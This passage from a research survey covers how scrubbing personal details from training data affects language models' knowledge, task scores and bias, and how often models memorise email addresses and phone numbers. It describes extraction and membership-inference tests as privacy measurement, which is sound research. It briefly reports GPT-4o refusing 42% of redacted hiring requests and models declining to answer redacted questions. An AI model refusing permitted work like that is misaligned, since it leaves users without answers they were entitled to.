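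|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.1 | 43.1 |
| Half | 43% | 20.9 | 44.5 |
| Three-quarters | 65% | 9.0 | 47.3 |
| All | 87% | 2.9 | 48.1 |

Replacing 43% of names reduced the model's recall by 39%. This gives a rough idea of how much recall a model could lose if a detector mistakes public figures for private people. In the name-recognition test described earlier, OpenAI's Privacy Filter marked 28% of notable people as private. If it made mistakes at the same rate throughout a corpus, and recall fell in the same proportion as in this experiment, a model might recall about a quarter fewer facts about notable people.

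That estimate is probably too high for a large web corpus. The filter would probably make fewer mistakes on full pages, and it leaves countries, companies and other names in place. A large corpus also repeats most well-known facts, so a model can learn them from the mentions that remain. The model would be more likely to miss facts about less famous public figures, because they appear less often.

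Cohen and colleagues used at most 20 billion tokens and leave open whether the same effects would appear at trillions. Apertus used 15 trillion, 750 times as many. More text gives a model more chances to learn from names that the detector misses. The collapse in closed-book recall is therefore an extreme result, obtained when the software masked nearly every name in a small corpus. A scrubber that accurately removed only private people's names would remove almost none of the facts tested in LAMA and SQuAD. In none of the experiments described here was a model pretrained on web text scrubbed in that way.

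The near-zero scores are also weak evidence of privacy. The researchers judged that the 10 to 13% of names their detector missed were more likely to be rare, as most private people's names are. The questions in LAMA and SQuAD are mainly about subjects notable enough for an encyclopaedia, so a model could fail almost all of them and still have learned where a private person works.

### Removing only contact details

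Some pipelines, at the other extreme, remove only email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. *Dolma* tested different ways of removing these details by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens and comparing the models on eight benchmarks. They performed equally well whether the details were deleted or replaced with placeholders.

The builders expected this result because their rules affected so little text. The pipeline inserted placeholders in one in 5,000 web documents and removed a further one in 100,000. Even if scrubbing had ruined all those documents, the effect on an average score would probably have been too small to see.

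The benchmarks were also not designed to detect the loss. They covered subjects such as school science and common sense, where questions can be answered without contact details. A model could be unable to give the phone number of any public helpline and still score just as well. The ablation therefore shows that this kind of scrubbing does not harm general ability, but it does not show that all useful knowledge is preserved.

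*KLUE* (2021), which presents a set of Korean language tests, compared pretraining with and without regex-based pseudonymisation and judged that such minimal changes struck a good balance. *DarkBERT* (2023) describes a model pretrained on pages from the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software such as Tor. Its developers replaced email and IP addresses with tokens such as ID_EMAIL. Many of the IP addresses belonged to Tor relays, which anyone can look up on the ordinary web, so replacing them also removed public technical information.

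### Clinical models with an unscrubbed control

Studies have tested pretraining on anonymised text using hospital records, which contain many names, dates and places that matter little to the tasks. Most of the models follow the design of BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. Developers use such models to classify text or mark terms in it, not to hold conversations.

Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data*, had the rare advantage of access to the original records. They used 17.9 gigabytes of notes from the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. An NER model marked nine types of detail, including names, ages, dates, phone numbers and health care units. The researchers then made one copy of the corpus that replaced these details with surrogates, and another that left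 out every sentence containing such a detail, which made it about 19% smaller than the original.

They continued the pretraining of the same Swedish BERT model separately on each copy. The model had originally been trained on newspapers, Wikipedia and government documents. For comparison, they used a model that colleagues had trained in much the same way on the unaltered records. The table shows each model's F1 after fine-tuning on six tasks.

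| Task | No clinical text | Unaltered records | Surrogates | Sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning diagnosis codes | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
| Finding personal details | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.929 |
| Finding clinical terms | 0.803 | 0.858 | 0.861 | 0.854 |
| Judging how certain a note's diagnoses are | 0.635 | 0.732 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| Marking diagnoses and their certainty | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.684 | 0.672 |
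| Identifying drug side effects | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.191 | 0.199 |

Pretraining on clinical records improved scores on every task, and scrubbing the records preserved most of the benefit. Pretraining on records with surrogates gave scores within 0.008 of those from unaltered records on all six tasks. Removing sentences that contained personal details lowered scores most on the task of finding such details, as expected, because it removed nearly every example of them. The drop on that task was only 0.012.

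The detector made many mistakes, which makes the result more reassuring about usefulness but less reassuring about privacy. It flagged about three details per 100 words, about twice an earlier estimate for these records, so the scrubber may have replaced a good deal of harmless text. On labelled test notes, the detector found 97% of first and last names but only 55% of full dates and 40% of phone numbers.

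*End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis, 2024) later added statistical tests. The researchers compared the model pretrained on surrogates with the one pretrained on unaltered records on five tasks, each with three versions of the fine-tuning data. They trained and tested on ten splits of the data, producing 300 fine-tuned models. Of the 150 comparisons between configurations, 24 were statistically significant, and none showed an advantage for pretraining on real details.

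With unaltered fine-tuning data, the surrogate model was significantly better at assigning diagnosis codes (0.835 against 0.821) and finding clinical terms (0.861 against 0.851). This does not show that surrogates improve pretraining, because all 300 models came from the same two pretrained models, and a chance difference between those two would affect every comparison. Also, if there were no real differences, seven or eight of the 150 tests would be expected to come out significant by chance at the 5% level.

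Scrubbing reduced performance in at least one comparison. In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025), training a larger relative of BERT on text without direct identifiers lowered its utility score from 0.83 to 0.79 after 16 passes over the data. That score is based on the model's own predictions, whereas the Swedish researchers fine-tuned their models on each task before scoring them, which may have made up for small losses.

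Pretraining on de-identified records is now common. *The First Norwegian Clinical Language Model Developed* (Norwegian Centre for E-health Research) describes a model further pretrained on pseudonymised notes. *KliniskVestBERT* (Autenried and Persia, 2026) presents three more models, pretrained on de-identified records from western Norway.

The Swedish results support this practice for medical classification, but they carry over poorly to general web pretraining. A model can assign a diagnosis code without knowing who the patient is, whereas many questions people ask a chatbot are about named people and places. The Swedish models had also learned names and other general knowledge from ordinary text before they were trained on hospital records. The experiment with continued training on anonymised text suggests that much of that knowledge would survive. Vakili and colleagues note that pretraining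 from scratch on pseudonymised text could give different results.

### What models learn to write in place of a name

Such tasks do little to test what a model writes where a name belongs. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (Landes, Chaise and colleagues, 2025) compared placeholders and surrogates directly, using two million notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Its curators had replaced personal details with tags made of brackets, asterisks and a description, such as "Doctor Last Name". These tags make up 6% of the text.

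The researchers continued pretraining four models on the tagged notes, and four identical models on a copy of the notes in which invented values replaced the tags. They then hid the tagged passages in some of the notes and had one model from each group fill the gaps.

| Text around the gap | Model trained on tags | Model trained on surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| The name after "Delivering OB: Dr." | An asterisk | Jones |
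| An admission date | A bracket, dashes and stray digits | 2011-9-9 |
| The name of a hospital | B s s | St Mary County |

The first model had learned to treat the tags' punctuation as part of medical writing. The second produced plausible details but wrote nonsense, such as "the site of the res of the 3", when a gap was long. Neither output reveals a real patient's details. A reader would recognise the asterisk as a gap but could easily take "Dr. Jones" for a fact.

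Landes and colleagues fine-tuned all eight models to find personal details in another set of medical records, and the models with more natural output did not reliably do better. Average F1 across types of detail was slightly higher with tags for the large English model (98.4 against 98.2) and with surrogates for the large multilingual one (98.0 against 97.7). The study had no comparison model pretrained on unscrubbed notes, because the public notes contain only tags in place of the personal details.

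Surrogates introduced errors of their own. The large English model trained on them more often mistook medical terms for places, including Medtronic, a maker of medical devices, and TSH, a thyroid hormone. However, it correctly treated "Gleason" as a cancer score, while the model trained on tags mistook it for a person. The surrogate values were often chosen carelessly. For example, ages were random numbers from 1 to 110 and could contradict the rest of a note.

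The Swedish researchers chose surrogates that kept more of the meaning. By the 2024 study, their software replaced a woman's name with another woman's name and a town with another in the same county, and moved dates by only a week or two. This may help explain why their models lost so little performance. Some replacements were still implausible, and in one of the researchers' own examples a patient goes skiing in an unlikely place.

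Pretraining on text with tags in place of names can prepare a model poorly for text with real names. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019) found that pretraining on the tagged MIMIC notes did not improve a model's ability to find personal details in other records. The paper's explanation is that sentences that would normally contain many different names became nearly identical once tags replaced the names. However, Landes and colleagues saw a small improvement with the same kind of text, from 97.2 to 97.7 for one model.

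Surrogates could also teach a model falsehoods about public figures. The closest test is the name-swapping ablation by Cohen and colleagues, which replaced names in the training text with random names of the same type. They report how well that model answered questions from retrieved passages, but not how well it answered without them, so it is unknown whether the model learned false facts or learned that the names and facts in its training text did not match.

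Conversational models can reproduce placeholders too. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), models fine-tuned on scrubbed text wrote tags such as PERSON in their answers even when the user had supplied the real name. Surrogates avoid this problem. In *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub, 2023), fine-tuning on text with surrogates also led to slightly better summaries than fine-tuning on text with numbered placeholders.

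Numbered placeholders let software restore the right names in a model's answer when a user's document mentions two people. The software replaces each name with a different numbered placeholder before passing the text to the model, then puts the name back wherever that placeholder appears in the answer. With plain tags, both people would appear as PERSON, and the software could not determine which name to restore.

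## Effects of redaction in fine-tuning data and prompts

Researchers have studied redaction (masking personal details, usually with placeholders) far more often in fine-tuning data and prompts than in pretraining data, because fine-tuning a small model can take just a few hours on one graphics processor and testing a prompt requires no training.

These experiments are only a partial guide to the effects of scrubbing pretraining data. Nearly all the models had already learned names and facts from unscrubbed text, so the tests measure how well a model performs when details are missing from its fine-tuning data or prompts, not what it would fail to learn if it never saw them. Many of the experiments also give redacted text to a model trained on ordinary text, whereas a developer who scrubs a pretraining corpus trains the model on redacted text and people then use it on ordinary text.

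### Small losses and large ones

Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, tested redaction in both fine-tuning data and prompts. They used spaCy to replace the names of people, places and organisations, as well as dates, times, email addresses, card numbers and titles of works, with tags such as NAME. They then fine-tuned two small models, BART and GPT-2. The table shows BART's scores.

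| Task | No redaction | Training and test text redacted | Only test text redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Classifying contract clauses (LEDGAR) | 87.0 | 87.0 | 85.7 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 85.9 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 90.4 | 88.5 | 83.8 |
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 74.9 | 57.7 | 60.2 |

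With redaction in both training and test text, BART lost 17 points on SQuAD and at most 2.2 on any other task. GPT-2 lost 7 points on SQuAD and at most 2.1 elsewhere. The answer to a SQuAD question about a passage is often a name or a date, which redaction can mask. The software also changed 82% of the test film reviews, but masking a director's name does not change whether a review is favourable.

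Pal and colleagues left out one combination, training on redacted text and testing on ordinary text, because they saw no practical use for it. That combination is the closest to removing personal information from a pretraining corpus.

The same study also tested three larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, on redacted questions. Redaction changed scores on film reviews by less than a point, but scores on several reasoning tests fell sharply.

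One of the test questions shows why. Seven friends each buy a book. Alice gets *Lolita*, Bob gets *Frankenstein*, and so on. They then swap books in pairs seven times, and the model must choose which of the seven titles Eve ends up with. The answer is *Lolita*, which passes from Alice to Dave to Fred to Eve.

In a question about friends swapping books, redaction replaces every friend's name with NAME. Each step then reads "NAME and NAME swap books", which makes the swaps impossible to follow. The software also mistakes *Lolita* and *Frankenstein* for people, so option A, the correct answer, and option B both become NAME.

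On questions of this kind, Claude's score fell from 100% to 4.8% and GPT-4o's from 99.6% to zero. Both scored below the roughly 14% expected from guessing because they tended to point out that information was missing and give no answer. Mistral sometimes numbered the identical tags itself and reasoned to the right option. Numbered placeholders, such as PERSON1 and BOOK1, would have kept the question solvable for all three models, so the drop in scores came from giving different people the same tag.

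Pal and colleagues then repeated the hardest tests with Claude, leaving in the types of detail that each task most depended on.

| Task | No redaction | Full redaction | Partial redaction | Types still masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and arithmetic from a passage (DROP) | 92.1 | 54.2 | 79.3 | Names, places, organisations |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 96.9 | 44.6 | 90.1 | Names, places, organisations |
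| Working out dates | 92.8 | 40.6 | 86.3 | Names |
| Tracking seven swapped objects | 100.0 | 4.8 | 93.0 | Places, organisations, dates |

Under partial redaction, most of the loss in mathematics disappeared even though names were still masked. A likely reason is that spaCy's date label also covers periods such as "three weeks", which a calculation may need. Scrubbers for pretraining text seldom mask dates or titles, so the scores under full redaction greatly overstate the harm these scrubbers would do. The DROP and GSM8K scores under partial redaction better indicate the effect of masking names.

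### What to put in the gap

Earlier studies compared different replacements for personal information. When Yermilov and colleagues fine-tuned a model to summarise news, the choice of detector affected the summaries' ROUGE-1 scores more than the choice of replacement did. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one.

| Replacement | spaCy as detector | Flair as detector |
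|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 41.9 | 40.3 |
| Numbered placeholders | 41.6 | 39.1 |

The score without redaction was 42.8. Flair lowered scores more because it found more names. In a separate test on news stories, Flair missed 2.5% of people's names and spaCy missed 23%, although Flair had the advantage of being trained on the same collection. For classifying film reviews, the scores for all the versions were within 0.8 points of the score for the original text.

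Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2022), in *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?*, tested the combination that Pal and colleagues left out, fine-tuning clinical models on altered text and testing them on the original text of six datasets. Replacing personal details with "XXXX" changed scores by between −1.2% and +1.6%. Masking every number lowered the score by 5.1% on a dataset where models had to find drug doses. Stronger methods lowered scores far more, by 8 to 22% for replacing nearly all the content words with synonyms and by 7 to 37% for merging records in groups of four.

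The small effect measured across the six datasets may understate the effect of masking personal details, because two of them came from MIMIC-III notes that were already tagged, leaving the software little to remove. *A pseudonymized corpus of occupational health narratives for clinical entity recognition* also found only small losses when tags or surrogates replaced personal details in Spanish medical text, but it trained each model only once and could not test whether the differences were significant. *Recovering from Privacy-Preserving Masking with Large Language Models* (2023) used language models to suggest words for the masked gaps, and models trained on the result performed about as well as models trained on the original text.

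A newer comparison supports the view that the detector matters more than the replacement. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, combined 15 detectors and gave the altered text to models without retraining them. For court judgments altered with surrogates, they measured how closely a name-recognition model's output on the altered text matched its output on the original. Agreement was 0.478 when words were replaced if any one detector flagged them, and 0.898 when most of the detectors had to flag them. Requiring a majority also leaves more real names in the text.

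Neither kind of replacement was better at everything. On German medical letters, a model's score for classifying sections fell from 0.749 to 0.677 with surrogates and to 0.711 with placeholders. Surrogates were far better for name recognition, where agreement was 0.611 compared with 0.004 for placeholders, but this was largely because the model never marked a placeholder as a name.

### A name detector that learned only placeholders

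A name detector trained on placeholders can be useless on real text. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, trained spaCy models to find personal details in synthetic English forms such as payslips, invoices and bank statements. They altered the training forms in different ways but tested every model on unaltered forms. The table shows the models' F1 scores.

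| Details in the training forms | 400 training forms | 160 training forms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.908 |
| Placeholders | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random invented values | 0.656 | 0.506 |
| Names, addresses and dates invented by a language model | Not tested | 0.346 |

The detector trained on placeholders learned to detect the placeholders themselves and found none of the real details. The detector trained on random invented values learned some of the patterns of names and addresses. It was rarely wrong when it marked something (precision was 0.98 with 400 forms), but it missed half the details.

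The language model's surrogates made the forms read more naturally than the random generator's did, but they were worse for training because they varied less. In 274 mentions of people, the language model used only 10 different names, several copied from the examples in its prompt, while the random generator used 31. Choosing surrogates only for how natural they look could therefore produce worse training data.

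The score of zero is an extreme result, because these detectors had no pretraining and therefore no other exposure to names. Models already trained on text containing names perform much better. For example, those that Landes and colleagues trained further on tagged hospital notes could still learn to find personal details in other records. But a language model pretrained from scratch would have the same difficulty as the detectors if placeholders replaced nearly every name in its corpus, until later training included real names.

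### Redacted prompts

Redacting a detail from a prompt harms the response only if the response depends on that detail, and often it doesn't. *Operationalizing Data Minimization* examined 1,190 personal details in real chatbot conversations.

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found that when Claude Sonnet 4 answered the prompts, 70% of the personal details in them could be removed, another 13% could be replaced with something vaguer, and the remaining 17% had to be kept. Names had to be kept in 11% of cases, and locations and times in about 24%.

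This may be why overall results differ so much. *Redakto* (2026) reports no substantial loss of usefulness in most of its tests. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), language models acting as judges preferred the answer to the original prompt 75 to 80% of the time. Those comparisons used small models and only 20 to 50 prompts each, and a preference doesn't show how much worse the other answer was.

*SurrogateShield* (2026) supports using surrogates rather than placeholders in prompts. Surrogates kept 94.9% of the original meaning on an automatic measure of similarity, compared with 81.6% for placeholders. Text that resembles the original scores higher on this measure, so surrogates would score higher even if they did not lead to more useful answers.

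*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest losses on RGB, a test in which models answer from retrieved documents, and suggests that more capable models may lose more because they rely more on specific names. The anonymised models in *Knowledgeless Language Models* did better than ordinary ones on similar tasks, probably because they had learned to work with numbered placeholders during training, while ordinary models had not seen them before the prompt.

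### Whether hiding names makes models fairer

Removing names from training text could reduce or increase a model's biases. Names indicate gender, ethnicity and age, so a model that rarely sees them is less likely to link them with stereotypes. But detectors miss some groups' names more often than others', so those groups' names would make up a larger share of the names that remain. Detectors also miss names more often in certain contexts, such as lists, and a model might associate the remaining names with those contexts.

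Current models respond to names. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between two first names to fill a blank in a sentence. Over 300,000 responses, the models tended to prefer names that were older, more popular, more often white and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect and race the smallest.

Removing names from prompts can reduce gender bias in a model's responses. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 Japanese-style résumés under male and female names. On a ten-point scale, the same résumé scored 0.16 points higher on average with a woman's name. Telling the models to ignore gender made no significant difference. When OpenAI's Privacy Filter masked the names, the gap almost vanished in four of the models. The researchers excluded the fifth,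 GPT-4o, because it refused 42% of the redacted requests.

The design guaranteed most of that result, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions. Real résumés contain other clues. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and varied only the languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering. Models could identify the intended ethnicity with an F1 of at least 0.925 and the intended gender with at least 0.911. The languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity.

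The 18 models in the study also favored some résumés over others with the same qualifications. Résumés with details typical of Chinese men usually ranked highest, and those with details typical of Malay and Indian women tended to rank near the bottom. In head-to-head comparisons, the average gap in win rate between the most and least favored groups was 6.5 percentage points. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so the gaps may be smaller with ordinary résumés.

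*Bias in Bios* (2019) deleted first names and words such as "she" and "Mr" from online biographies before training a classifier on them to predict each person's occupation, but the classifier still used other words as proxies for gender. *What's in a Name?* (2019) instead used the names during training to discourage a similar classifier from linking a person's predicted occupation to their name. This reduced race and gender bias with almost no loss of accuracy. A developer who had already removed the names could not use this method.

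### Swapping names during pretraining

The study closest to a test of redaction at pretraining scale swapped names instead of hiding them. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) trained software to rewrite text so that it referred to a different gender, race or age group, changing names, pronouns and words such as "grandparent". They then pretrained FairBERTa on rewritten text and compared it with RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained on the original text.

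The table shows three kinds of bias test. The HolisticBias score is the percentage of comparisons in which a model treats descriptions of different groups differently. The association test score is the percentage of tests that find a significant link between groups and other concepts. Lower is better on both. The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so the ideal is 50.

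| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Association tests | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
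| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |

FairBERTa did better in 10 of the 14 comparisons and worse in three. Its average score on six language-understanding tasks was also slightly higher at both sizes. Those tasks do not test whether it had learned false facts, which is a risk because the software could turn Queen Victoria into "King Victor".

These results are only weak evidence about scrubbing, because swapping makes the groups more equally represented, whereas masking hides them. The software also changed pronouns and other words, so changing names may have contributed little to the improvement.

 

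In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) also studied gender bias, but changed only pronouns. They swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain stereotyped professions, then resumed the pretraining of partly trained models. They conclude that current ways of finding the training documents behind a model's behaviour only partly account for its biases.

No experiment at pretraining scale appears to have masked names and then measured bias. *Knowledgeless Language Models* masked names but left pronouns in, and warns that a model could still learn gender bias from the pronouns. The effect of missing some groups' names more often than others' seems to be untested, even in fine-tuning. A direct test would compare models trained on two scrubbed copies of the same corpus. In one copy, the detector would miss some groups' names more often. The other would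 have the same number of misses, spread evenly across groups.

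## How much personal information models memorise from unscrubbed text

The privacy gained by scrubbing a corpus depends on how many personal details a model would reproduce if trained on the unscrubbed text. Researchers can measure this reliably only when the training data is public, because they need to know which details the model saw. Most studies test discoverable memorisation, in which the tester already has the text that preceded each detail.

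### Details that the Pythia models reproduced

Subramani and colleagues tested memorisation of the 483 details they had confirmed by hand in the Pile, using six models from Pythia, an open family trained on that corpus. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each detail and had it continue with the most probable token at every step. A detail counted as memorised only if the model reproduced all of it exactly.

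The largest of the six models, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the details, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The table shows the percentages by type. The sample sizes in the headings are worked out from the published percentages.

| Parameters | Email addresses (214) | IP addresses (127) | Phone numbers (61) | Phone numbers with +1 (81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
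| 160 million | 2.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 410 million | 8.4 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 1 billion | 12.6 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4 | 11.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6 | 14.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6 | 14.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

Larger models reproduced more email and IP addresses, although the rates stopped rising at 2.8 billion parameters. The rate for phone numbers showed no clear trend. The largest model reproduced only six of the 142 phone numbers, so one more or one fewer would noticeably change its rate.

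The overall rate of 13.6% also depends on the mix of types in the sample. Email addresses make up 44% of the sample but, by the researchers' estimate, about 73% of the real details their detectors found in the Pile. The rates for each type are therefore more useful than the overall rate.

Longer prompts led to closer matches. Subramani and colleagues measured this with a similarity score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with each character that would have to change. With only ten tokens of preceding text, the largest model still averaged 0.34. This score is weak evidence of memorisation, because any two 20-character Gmail addresses score at least 0.5 by sharing "@gmail.com". The model also gave the right area code for 20% of ordinary phone numbers, but it could have inferred some of these from a place name in the prompt.

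An attacker can prompt a model more than once. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, gave Pythia models the text before an email address or phone number in each of 500 Pile documents and sampled 32 continuations for each prompt. Maricato also prompted the models with unrelated text and did not count an address or number if the model produced it there too, which excluded addresses that a model writes in almost any context.

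The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 16.6% of the details under this rule, compared with 5.6% for the 410-million-parameter model. The larger model reproduced 21.3% of email addresses (26.7% before the control) and 9.5% of phone numbers. The phone number rate is higher than in the earlier test, probably because the model had 32 attempts instead of one. Maricato also selected the details with regexes, so some of the "phone numbers" may be other strings of digits, as most phone detections in the Pile audit were.

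The largest model reproduced 35.8% of the personal details in code, markup and configuration files, compared with 12.1% of those in prose. Programmers often copy files between projects along with the notices that name the original developer, so the same address can appear many times. Yet pipelines such as Apertus's scrub code the least.

### Details that a model could have guessed

A model that completes an email address correctly may have inferred it from the prompt rather than memorised it. Anyone who knows that Ruth Pellmore works at Ashcombe Forge could guess her address after a few attempts. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, examined how much apparent memorisation such clues could explain.

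They measured the overlap between a detail and its prompt, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, the calculation finds the longest unbroken part of the username that appears in the prompt, does the same for the domain without its ending, and divides the combined length of the two matches by the combined length of the username and domain:

overlap = (matched username characters + matched domain characters) / (all username characters + all domain characters)

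In the invented paragraph about Pellmore, the prompt contains eight consecutive letters, "pellmore", of the nine-letter username "rpellmore". The name of the town in the prompt contains the first eight letters of the 13-letter domain "ashcombeforge". The prompt therefore gives the model most of the address, with an overlap of (8 + 8) / (9 + 13), or 0.73.

Luo and colleagues collected nearly 49,000 sets of a name, email address and phone number, in 32 languages, from the multilingual web corpus mC4. They tested three models trained on mC4, with 560 million to 13 billion parameters. The table shows what the largest model recovered.

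| What the attacker supplies | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens before the detail | 1.08% | 0.23% |
| The person's name, sometimes with their other contact detail | 0.06% | Less than 0.01% |

When the researchers supplied the preceding text, overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses that the model recovered and 0.50 for those it did not. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a nearly identical number, such as a fax number that differed only in the last digit or two. The model recovered almost none of the details with low overlap.

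When the prompt gave only a name, or a name and a phone number, about 80% of the recovered addresses were Gmail addresses, mostly in common forms such as "firstname.surname". The researchers also asked the models for lists of personal email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. Of the email addresses the largest model produced, 140 (0.29%) were real. The models often produced generic addresses, such as those beginning with "info@".

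The largest model completed details from 16,826 sets that were not in the training text about as often as details it had been trained on, when both had the same overlap with the prompt. Clues in the prompt were therefore enough to produce nearly all of the successes. This comparison is more convincing evidence of guessing than high overlap alone, because a model could have memorised an address that was also easy to guess.

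Removing Pellmore's address from a corpus does not stop a model from guessing it, so a developer who counts guesses as memorisation will expect scrubbing to prevent more leaks than it can.

A few results do look like memorisation. In Belarusian text, the largest model reproduced one email address that had no overlap with its prompt. It also reproduced an English phone number with an overlap of only 0.20.

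### How far guessing explains the Pythia results

Luo and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to the email addresses in the Pythia tests, because the name of a person or company often comes shortly before an email address, and Subramani and colleagues did not check their prompts for such clues. Maricato's control does not solve this problem. A model that works out an address from a name will not produce it from an unrelated prompt without the name, so the guess still counts as a leak.

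IP addresses and phone numbers are much harder to guess from names than email addresses are. They account for 24 of the 66 details that the largest Pythia model reproduced in Subramani and colleagues' test. Even if the model guessed all 42 email addresses, it still reproduced about 9% of the IP addresses and phone numbers. Some of those could have come from a similar number in the prompt, as in the fax examples, so the share it memorised may be below 9%.

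The email addresses were probably not all guesses either. Luo and colleagues tested GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model trained, like Pythia, on the Pile. They used emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of that corpus. GPT-J reproduced 333 addresses, or 0.95%. The average overlap was 0.77 for these and 0.55 for the rest, a much smaller difference than in the multilingual tests, so clues may explain less of GPT-J's success. The researchers report no comparison with unseen addresses for this model.

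Pythia's rate for email addresses is about 20 times GPT-J's rate on the Enron emails, and clues are probably not the only reason. The Pythia samples came from many parts of the Pile, including code, where the same details are often repeated. A high rate in one part of a corpus is weak evidence of a high rate in another.

### An experiment with invented biographies

The effect of repetition is difficult to isolate in ordinary text. A company's support address appears on more pages than a private person's address, but it may also be easier to predict. If a model reproduces the support address more often, either difference could be the reason.

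In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by adding invented biographies to a pretraining corpus. Each gave a fictional person's name, nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and a long identification code. The researchers randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted material, so that stray copies would not affect the counts.

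Because the assignment was random, biographies with 16 copies differ systematically from those with one copy only in the number of copies. If the model completes them more accurately, the extra copies must be the cause. The biographies with no copies show how much the model can guess, which addresses Luo and colleagues' objection. This baseline is needed because models that had seen none of the biographies could sometimes infer a nationality from a name.

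The main models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each model trained on text with insertions had a counterpart trained without them. The insertions, which also included book passages and test questions, made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

More copies led to more memorisation, and the larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one to memorise the details. With 16 copies in the 100-billion-token corpus, the larger model identified nearly all the missing details when the attacker supplied most of the biography, but it did much worse when the attacker had only a name.

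The type of detail mattered too. The models often completed email addresses correctly, even when the prompt gave little else about the person. They could complete the identification code when given all the preceding text, but not when given only the name. Someone who knows only a person's name may therefore be unable to extract a detail that the model has memorised.

Models can also memorise personal details that are repeated in different words. In another version of the experiment, the researchers inserted paraphrases of each biography instead of identical copies, and the 8-billion-parameter model still learned the details. At high numbers of copies, the model trained on paraphrases answered prompts containing only a name more accurately than the model trained on identical text.

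This may help explain why removing duplicate documents did not reduce leaks in Maricato's study, since an email address can still appear in many different documents. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced 12.8% of the details after training on the full Pile and 14.0% after training on a version without near-duplicate documents, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison is imperfect because the deduplicated corpus was smaller, so the model went through it about one and a half times to reach the same amount of training.

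### Dilution in a larger corpus

Wei and colleagues found that the risk depended on how frequent a text was relative to the size of the corpus, so a fixed number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus. They call this dilution.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the score of a test that distinguishes inserted biographies from those left out, based on how well the model predicts each one. The score is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen inserted biography above one that was left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

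| Copies | Frequency in 100 billion tokens | Frequency in 500 billion tokens | Score with 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One per 100 billion | One per 500 billion | 0.54 |
| 4 | One per 25 billion | One per 125 billion | 0.65 |
| 16 | One per 6.3 billion | One per 31 billion | 0.90 |
| 64 | One per 1.6 billion | One per 7.8 billion | 1.00 |
| 256 | One per 0.4 billion | One per 2 billion | 1.00 |

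Suppose a corpus of 500 billion tokens contains the biography of a farrier named Ruth Pellmore once, and that of a better-known farrier 64 times. A test of whether a model was trained on a given biography barely detects Pellmore's, with a score of 0.54, but detects the other farrier's perfectly.

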